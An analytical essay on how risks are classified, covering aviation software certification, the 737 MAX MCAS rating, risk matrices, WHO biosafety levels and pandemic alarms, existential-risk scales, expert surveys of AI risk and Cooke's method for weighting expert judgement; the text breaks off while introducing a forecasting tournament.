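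Redundancy works better, at least for hardware. If two channels each have a 3-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in that hour is about one in a billion. Engineers can measure each channel's failure rate and combine the rates in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures lead to the accident. Most claims to meet the one-in-a-billion standard rest on such calculations.

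For software, the equivalent is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million and receive one input per second. If they fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the voting system fails about once per 100 million hours. If they do not, it could fail as often as about once per 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A plausible reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others and different teams make mistakes on the same ones.

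Testing whether the versions fail independently runs into the original problem of failures too rare to observe. If the versions failed together once per ten million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers are in "a terrible bind", because they want to use computers where lives are at stake but cannot show by experiment that the computers are reliable enough.

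Computing has since become much cheaper. Ten thousand simulators running at a hundred times normal speed would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but point out that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Simulated flights also include only the situations their designers thought of.

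### Evidence about how the software was written

Regulators dealt with the problem by leaving software faults out of the one-in-a-billion figure and instead assigning software a level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A requires the most work, including tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the decision's outcome by itself. Level D requires far less. The levels govern how developers write and check the code, and even a program that satisfies Level A has no measured failure rate.

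The standard's drafters had looked for a numerical method and found none that deserved enough confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini unkindly paraphrased this position as saying that, since nobody can prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Their main objection, which is hard to answer, is that if a one-in-a-billion limit comes from an analysis of acceptable risk, it should cover all causes of a crash, including design errors.

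Some defenders used the same mathematics to argue that the standard should not require the figure, because no one can demonstrate it, according to Littlewood and Strigini's account of the debate 18 years later. Some practitioners went further and rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They wanted better engineering practices instead. Ladkin (2005) also recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

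Defenders of relying on process are right that a made-up number would be worse than none, but their case would be much stronger if anyone had recorded how well the processes work. Littlewood and Strigini complain that decades of experience have produced little hard evidence of this. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of a program later turns out to be false. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can sometimes estimate software reliability, and that when they can, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

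The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends another approach, in which developers state explicitly what they claim about a system and support the claim with evidence. This does not produce a one-in-a-billion figure either, but it lets a reviewer see how far the evidence supports the claim.

British nuclear regulators were more cautious. Under the early-1990s guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once per 10,000 demands, however carefully it was written. Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. This rule limits the harm from overconfidence, but it is harder to apply to an aircraft that cannot fly without its computers.

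### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight control system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing assigned a severity class to an MCAS malfunction in its functional hazard assessment, in which engineers identify how each system could malfunction and how serious the effects would be.

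Boeing rated an erroneous stabilizer movement by MCAS as "major". According to the Indonesian accident investigation's findings, published by AirInsight, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counteract the movement with the elevator alone, using the control column. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that this reasoning assumed the crew would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds.

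This rating also reduced the analysis that followed, including much of the work that might have shown the rating was too low. Boeing had to build fault trees and trace the effects of individual component failures only for conditions rated hazardous or catastrophic. The permitted probability for a major condition is also 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one.

During development, Boeing raised MCAS's maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that this was much more than the original safety assessment had specified. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that, because of the lower classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or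 examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly by mistake.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing everyone on board. In its review of the 737 MAX's return to service, the FAA (2021) lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

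The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which focuses on the alerts and indications that crews face at the same time as the malfunction. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several of these at once could affect the pilots' response, a finding reproduced in *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents*. The regulator was partly at fault, because FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction about multiple alerts, as the NTSB noted when it published its recommendations.

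Indonesian investigators also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that had supplied a component. But they concluded that MCAS should have had a redundant, fail-safe design. A "catastrophic" rating would have shown Boeing that it needed one, because a single bad sensor should never be able to cause a failure in that class.

Pasquini, Pozzi and Save had described the general weakness years earlier in *A critical view of severity classification in risk assessment methods* (2011). They object that severity classes tend to link one hazard, considered in isolation, to one consequence. They also think these methods take too little account of the people who operate the system. Both criticisms apply to MCAS, because the malfunction looked manageable by itself and the difficulty came from everything else happening in the cockpit.

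Boeing could also have tested the assumption that failed. Nobody can fly for three billion hours, but a company can put ordinary crews in a simulator, give them the fault with all its alerts, and time their response. A few dozen trials might have shown that assuming a three-second response was too optimistic.

Boeing eventually redid the analysis. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board accepted an integrated safety assessment dated 25 August 2020 and closed its request for the final MCAS fault trees. In 2014, before the MAX entered service, the NTSB had asked the FAA for written guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA says the circular it issued with the 2024 rule contains that guidance.

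### Cox's case against risk matrices

A table of severity classes and permitted probabilities becomes a risk matrix once it includes a rating for each combination. Cox showed in 2008 that these matrices, besides being coarse, can give a smaller risk a worse rating than a larger one.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* retells an example of two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both fall in the top frequency band. The first is rated medium because an ounce counts as negligible, while the second is rated high because ten pounds counts as at least marginal. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. If the harm depends on the total amount spilled, a manager who follows the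 ratings will repair the less harmful leak first.

Cox also found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Aviation rules deliberately create this pattern by requiring more severe failures to be less likely. If every failure condition were at its permitted limit, the lower probability of each more severe class would offset its greater severity, leaving little difference in risk for the matrix to detect.

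It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tried a matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, where the worst infections were also generally the rarest. The "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection rated "medium" had a greater calculated risk than every one rated "low". They obtained reversals only after adding invented data points that followed the same general trend. They concluded that users should not abandon matrices altogether, but should let them inform decisions rather than determine them. These results are modestly reassuring, since the study covered just 12 infections and its severity scores rested on judgement.

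Practitioners defend matrices on different grounds. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values them mainly for keeping a workshop on track and getting people to discuss risks, which he says is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later reply, he argues that critics study poorly defined matrices without the information that real users put into them. Clear definitions would help, but the matrix in the fuel-leak example puts the leaks in the wrong order even with exact quantities.

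The objection matters less for certification than for setting priorities. A manufacturer has to bring every failure condition below the limit for that condition, so it does not need to know which of two acceptable conditions is worse, but an organisation deciding which hazards to fix first does. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example matrix from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority that multiplies the likelihood and severity ranks, which makes a "remote" and "hazardous" event appear twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. With the tenfold steps typical of such matrices, the first event is actually 100 times as risky.

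## Dangerous pathogens and the World Health Organization's top alarm

Boeing rated a malfunction without paying enough attention to the cockpit conditions in which pilots would face it. Laboratories can make a similar mistake if they choose precautions based only on the pathogen and not on what staff do with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) changed its advice to laboratories in 2020 largely for this reason. WHO also grades outbreaks, and it may have to raise its highest alarm before anyone knows how deadly the disease is.

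### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups classify pathogens and biosafety levels classify laboratories, both on a scale from 1 to 4. The AI developer Anthropic modelled its own safety levels on biosafety levels. In WHO's older scheme, a pathogen's risk group depends on how serious a disease it causes, how it spreads, which hosts it infects, and whether effective prevention and treatment are available locally. Each country draws up its own list, so a pathogen's risk group can differ between countries.

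| Number | Risk group (the pathogen) | Example | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause disease | Baker's yeast | Open bench and basic hygiene |
| 2 | Causes disease, but rarely a serious hazard, and treatable | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Ventilated cabinet for work that creates aerosols |
| 3 | Causes serious disease, usually treatable | Tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinet for all work with the pathogen, air flowing inward |
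| 4 | Causes serious disease, spreads readily, usually untreatable | Ebola virus | Airlock, sealed cabinets or pressurised suits, filtered exhaust |

Because the two rankings use matching numbers, people may assume that a group 3 pathogen always belongs in a level 3 laboratory. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) calls this a misconception and no longer uses the numbers to set precautions. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus, for example, poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The danger depends on the procedure and on how well the staff carry it out.

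Under the new approach, a laboratory rates the likelihood of an exposure or release as unlikely, possible or likely, and the consequences as negligible, moderate or severe. Together, these ratings give an initial risk from very low to very high. Very low and low risks need only the "core requirements" that apply to all laboratories, medium and high risks need "heightened control measures", and very high risks need "maximum containment measures". The table gives WHO's examples for a pathogen that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment.

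| Work with the pathogen | Initial risk | Measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sample | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Examining sputum under a microscope | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing it on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened | Low |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres, including resistant strains | High | Heightened | Low to medium |
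| Growing over 10 litres to infect animals by aerosol | High | Heightened | Medium |

A laboratory that looked only at the risk group would take the same precautions for all five tasks. Those precautions would be wasteful for the genetic test, and their cost could keep poorer countries from offering it. WHO also concludes that even the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker", citing a review in which human factors, rather than equipment failures, caused most recent laboratory infections.

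These are good reasons for the change, but it has drawbacks. The new method is a risk matrix and has the coarseness that Cox criticised, although WHO calls its grid a simplified example and tells users to keep applying professional judgement. The greater weakness is that each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of national law. WHO warns organisations not to accept more risk merely to avoid paying for precautions, but a laboratory short of money has an obvious reason to do so. An inspector can also check a laboratory more easily against a fixed list of level 3 requirements than against the laboratory's own assessment. American guidance still uses the four biosafety levels.

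WHO allows less flexibility at the highest level of risk. Work with a pathogen that has been eradicated worldwide requires maximum containment, because a release could be catastrophic. Only a few laboratories in the world have the facilities for it. WHO says it cannot write one set of requirements for all such work, so it wants experienced international experts to consider each case, normally with the government involved.

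A laboratory may lack the information to fully assess a sample from an outbreak of unknown cause. WHO advises staff to treat all such material as infectious and to ask for the patient's medical data, the place the sample came from, and whatever investigators know about deaths and the route of transmission. National authorities or WHO may then issue special instructions. This is a mild form of precautionary assignment, because staff assume the sample is infectious but do not send it straight to maximum containment. That seems a sensible compromise, since a long wait for one of the few maximum-containment laboratories would delay the diagnosis.

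### Phase 6 in 2009

In April 2009, laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in patients in Mexico and the United States. At the time, WHO graded the threat of pandemic influenza in six phases. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and Phase 6, the highest, required them in at least one more country in a different region. No phase depended on how ill the virus made people.

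WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June. By then countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths, and the Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

Leaving severity out of the definition made practical sense because laboratories can show within weeks that a virus has reached another region, but its fatality rate takes much longer to establish. Suppose a virus infects a million people and kills 200, a true rate of 0.02 percent. If doctors test only the sickest 1 percent, and this group includes everyone who dies, they find 10,000 cases and 200 deaths. The rate appears to be 2 percent, 100 times too high.

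Deaths also lag behind diagnoses, which makes the rate look too low. If total cases double every week and patients who die do so two weeks after diagnosis, today's deaths come from a time when there were a quarter as many cases. Dividing deaths by today's total cases gives a quarter of the correct rate. Together, the two errors would make the virus in this example appear to kill 0.5 percent of patients. If doctors found every case, the lag alone would make a virus that kills 2 percent appear to kill 0.5 percent too.

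The reports available on 11 June 2009 gave the same figure of about 0.5 percent, with 144 deaths among nearly 30,000 cases. Under the assumptions in these examples, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 2 percent. Governments could not wait for a better estimate before ordering vaccine, because manufacturers need months to produce it.

The final death toll is uncertain too. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but many people died without a test. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gives estimates from 105,700 to 395,600, similar to the toll of a relatively mild influenza season. "Milder than feared" is accurate, but it understates the harm to children and young adults, who made up an unusually large share of the dead. The pandemic therefore took more years of life than an ordinary season does.

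### The charge of industry influence

Many people had assumed that a pandemic must kill on a large scale. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, until WHO removed the description in May 2009. Critics concluded that WHO had lowered its standard so that it could declare a pandemic. Some European governments also had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect at Phase 6, so the declaration was worth a great deal to manufacturers.

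In June 2010 the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs or vaccines. WHO had not published these ties. It was also keeping secret the names of the outside experts on the Emergency Committee, which advised Chan on the pandemic. WHO said this protected the members from pressure. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the secrecy and the public money spent on the response. Chan replied that commercial interests had played no part in her decisions, and WHO published the members' names when the pandemic ended that August.

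By then a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, was at work. IP-Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011) reported that the committee's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), reached the same conclusion. The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It also found that the formal definition of a pandemic had never included severity, although the website had suggested otherwise.

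The same report criticizes WHO for needlessly complicated phases, for having no consistent measure of severity, and for failing to clear up the confusion over the definition. It also says that the secrecy about the Emergency Committee was a mistake and that WHO's procedures for handling conflicts of interest were too weak.

WHO had set up the review, so the review's verdict on WHO's honesty is not fully independent. The better defence is that the virus had plainly met the published conditions for Phase 6, which explains the declaration without a commercial motive. This defence does less to answer suspicions about the guidance, which experts had written before the outbreak. If some of them had undisclosed ties to manufacturers, readers could not judge whether the advice on drugs was impartial, and WHO could easily have disclosed any such ties.

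The committee recommended simpler phases and a separate assessment of severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four and told countries to base their own measures on local risk, so national spending depended less on the global phase. Fineberg (2015), in *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, also repeats the committee's warning that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic. The virus that tested the alarm was relatively mild, so it did not show whether governments could cope with a worse one.

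### An alarm with no intermediate level

Unlike the influenza phases, which covered one disease, WHO's general alarm is the public health emergency of international concern. It comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties. To declare one, the Director-General must find that an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. An Emergency Committee gives advice, but the Director-General decides. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which governments do not have to follow.

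For years WHO had no level of alert above or below this emergency. That caused difficulty in January 2020, when the Emergency Committee was divided over the new coronavirus in China. On 23 January the committee complained about the all-or-nothing choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later. It began calling COVID-19 a pandemic in March, but the word then had no legal meaning under the regulations. As WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* points out, the January declaration was already the highest alarm available. Many governments still did little until March.

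Countries amended the regulations in June 2024. Drafts had included a lower "early action alert", but the adopted text adds a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". Think Global Health links the new tier to the slow response of WHO and its member states to COVID-19. According to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the amendments took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025 and give WHO no new powers. The United States had rejected them in July 2025.

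| | International emergency | Pandemic emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Extraordinary, from any cause | An international emergency caused by a communicable disease |
| Spread | A risk to other countries | Wide spread to and within several countries* |
| Health systems | No condition | Unable to cope in those countries* |
| Disruption | No condition | Substantial social or economic disruption* |
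| Response | May need international coordination | Needs rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving all parts of government and society |

*A high risk of this is enough.

To count as a pandemic emergency, an outbreak must meet every condition in the right-hand column. The Director-General again decides after considering the Emergency Committee's advice. Because a high risk is enough for three of the conditions, WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. The regulations do not state what probability counts as high, so two careful Directors-General could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

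The new tier gives governments a clearer signal once an outbreak threatens the whole world. It does not address the complaint from January 2020 that experts who were worried but undecided had no lesser warning to give. It also makes the older alarm the second highest, which some governments might treat as permission to wait.

### Ebola below the top tier

The first prominent decision about the new tier came in 2026, when an epidemic of Ebola disease broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency on 17 May on the basis of ten confirmed cases, two of them in Uganda. Eight of the first 13 samples from the Congo had tested positive, and clusters of deaths were appearing across Ituri province, which suggested that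 the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected.

Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, the first time a Director-General had done so. He also ruled that it was not a pandemic emergency, which WHO (2026) calls "the new and highest classification". The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with both decisions, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

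Acting early was the right choice, since the outbreak proved far larger. The early figures would have been a poor guide to how deadly it was. On 16 May the Congo had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, a ratio of 33 percent. Four days later the ratio had fallen to about 23 percent, because suspected cases had more than doubled. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, or 48.9 percent. These ratios are not strictly comparable, since suspected cases include people with other illnesses and confirmed cases exclude people who were never tested.

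In August, WHO again found no pandemic emergency (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In November it continued the international emergency without announcing a higher one, and no outbreak appears to have received the top classification by then. Kenya and Nigeria had reported cases, but neither had new ones in the latest update.

In its May declaration, WHO explained why the epidemic was an international emergency but not why it fell short of the higher tier, a pandemic emergency. The likely reason is the epidemic's limited reach. WHO rated the global risk as low in May, and a pandemic emergency requires wide spread, or a high risk of it, in several countries. A disease that kills nearly half its confirmed patients can therefore stay below the top tier, while the 2009 influenza, with a far lower fatality rate, reached the top phase. This is defensible for a global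 alarm, as long as nobody takes the lower tier to mean that the disease is less deadly.

Money may again depend on whether WHO declares its top level of alarm, a pandemic emergency. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in February 2026 they were still negotiating an annex that had to be finished before countries could sign. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to a fifth of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. This arrangement would help countries that might otherwise wait longest for vaccines, but it would also give governments and companies a financial interest in whether WHO declares an emergency.

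## Catastrophes without precedent: severity scales and expert panels

WHO can compare a new epidemic with earlier ones, even if the first figures are misleading, but human extinction has no past cases and would leave no one to record it. People who define categories for such events usually first describe how bad the outcome would be, then ask specialists how likely it is.

### Scope and severity

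The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the best-known chart of this kind in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom calls a risk "existential" if it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In 2013 he extended the scope axis to future generations, so that an existential catastrophe is one that ruins the prospects of nearly everyone who would have lived later.

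The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people but was not existential, because humanity recovered. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed no one. The grid classifies events but contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to judge how much anyone should worry about them.

"Potential" is also hard to measure, so Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, build their scale around human extinction, which has a clearer definition. They rank the collapse of civilisation and "global catastrophes" that kill about a billion people as less severe than extinction, and the end of all life on Earth and the end of every civilisation in the reachable universe as more severe.

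### Six colours

Their scale borrows its colours from the Torino scale for asteroids, but it rates a whole class of events, such as all asteroid impacts, instead of one object. Each colour also corresponds to a level of effort from an earlier classification by Tonn and Stiefel.

| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Matching effort | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
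| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Large asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public programmes | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 |

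Most of the bands span a factor of 100 because Turchin and Denkenberger think specialists can estimate these probabilities, at best, to the nearest power of ten. They criticize one survey's estimate of a 19 percent chance of extinction this century as meaninglessly precise.

They also have deeper objections to relying on probability alone. A one-off event has no frequency to measure. The historical record is also biased, because people can only look back on a history their ancestors survived. Even with a correct probability, a government would not know whether it could prevent the event, how soon it would have to start, or whether one disaster would make another more likely.

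The scale therefore allows adjustments, such as counting smaller disasters for their chance of leading to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger put that chance at 1 percent or more for a global catastrophe and 10 percent for a collapse of civilisation. Multiplying their own probability estimates by these figures mostly reproduces the colours they assigned. For example, they estimate a 1 percent chance per year that global food production will fall by a tenth, or about 63 percent over a century. One percent of that is about 0.6 percent, which is orange. They give a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity a 10 percent chance this century. One percent of that is 0.1 percent, exactly on the line between yellow and orange, and they rate the pandemic yellow.

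The rating for AI does not follow this arithmetic. Their chart puts the chance of a catastrophe from non-aligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at 1 to 10 percent this century. That probability alone would make the risk orange, but they rate it red. The higher rating presumably reflects the scale of the harm, since they think such an AI could spread through the universe and stop other civilisations from appearing.

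Timing can also change a colour. A danger that people must act on within about five years may move up one step, and one that could begin at any moment can become purple. The authors warn against raising colours for urgency too freely, because there will always be a smaller but more urgent problem to draw attention away from extinction.

They deliberately set few rules for combining these adjustments and leave the details to the specialists who use the scale. Two panels could therefore agree on every fact and still choose different colours. A reader who sees only "red" also cannot tell whether it reflects a high probability, a vast outcome or a short deadline. Publishing the unadjusted colour beside the final one would fix much of this.

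When the probability of a risk is unknown, Turchin and Denkenberger say the colour can stand for the amount of prevention required. This is partly circular, since the amount of prevention a risk deserves depends on how likely it is. They reply that the right response often changes little with the exact probability, giving the example of an asteroid with a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of hitting. The reply has some force, but on their own scale 5 percent is orange and 25 percent is red, and the two colours require very different levels of effort.

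### What 272 experts expected from AI

A colour assigned by two people depends on the judgement of just those two. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only risks within their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

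Each expert divided 100 points among five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. Ten points on the top level meant a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The full definitions cover ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
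| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

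MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Extinction and a $100 billion loss with no deaths therefore both count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for every kind of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

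The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The top level had begun at $10 billion, but in a trial run experts pointed out that some existing harms cost more than that each year. The researchers then raised the threshold without extending the level below.

The experts considered two futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

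| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Mitigations reduced every risk, but none fell below 5 percent.

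The average severities are averages of ranks, so they have the problem Stevens described. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 points, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a much higher chance of catastrophe. The probability column is more useful, since the step from level 3 to level 4 covers everything from a hundred deaths to a million.

The 18 probabilities cannot be added together either, because a single disaster could involve a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a race between companies, and would then count under all three headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

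### How far the experts disagreed

For dangerous capabilities, the 95 percent confidence interval for the panel's average runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, but the experts' individual estimates varied much more widely. Most expected harm near "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to put on the top level. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at 40 percent, while the panel's average was about 14 percent. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

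Some of the spread in the experts' answers probably came from the question itself. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from biased systems or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Another reasoned from yearly losses, although the question asked about five years. The question about AI welfare worked worst because none of the ten kinds of harm covered it. The researchers warn against taking its low ratings to mean that AI welfare is unimportant.

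The project's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That may be right for a million deaths but is less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy, and the published averages do not separate the two. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

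The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. The results are better evidence of which AI risks specialists consider most serious than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Scoring the experts

Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI and did not test how well they estimate probabilities. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test this and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert first answers "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight. The panel that estimated tornado wind speeds skipped this step and weighted every expert equally.

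For each seed question, the expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle figures 45 percent of the time, between the middle and high figures another 45 percent, and above the high figure 5 percent. The analyst compares these expected shares (p) with the actual shares (s):

I = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p) over the four ranges

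For N questions, the analyst calculates 2 × N × I and looks up this value in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions. The second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and the true value falls outside them six times, three times on each side. Then I = 0.6 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45) = 0.75, and 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly only about 0.2 percent of the time.

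Scoring people on calibration alone would reward them for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The information scores in this example are invented.

| Expert | Answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 85.5% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.5 | 0.7% |
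| Vague | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 13.8% |

If the three then put the chance of some disaster at 5, 40 and 15 percent, the simple average is 20 percent, but the weighted average is about 7 percent because the overconfident expert gets almost no weight. Analysts often also exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The result can then depend on one or two people, which is a concern when the test had only ten questions.

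Cooke's method was tried early on in an emergency on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. Willy Aspinall, a volcanic and earthquake hazard specialist, used it to combine the judgements of the scientists monitoring the volcano, as he recounted in *Nature* in 2010. The scientists estimated the chances of events such as a larger explosion, and officials received a single set of figures instead of a public argument among volcanologists. The case is a good example of elicitation under pressure, but the volcanologists had other eruptions to learn from and found out within months whether many of their forecasts were right.

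Researchers can also check the method by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and seeing how well the weighted panel answers the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017 and found that weighting by performance usually beat equal weighting. But both groups of questions came from the same sets, so this cannot show that the weights hold for a very different kind of question.

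### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" directly about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of the experts specialized in particular risks, and the superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier contests on ordinary questions about politics and economics. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100. The expert figures in the last two rows come from specialists in AI.

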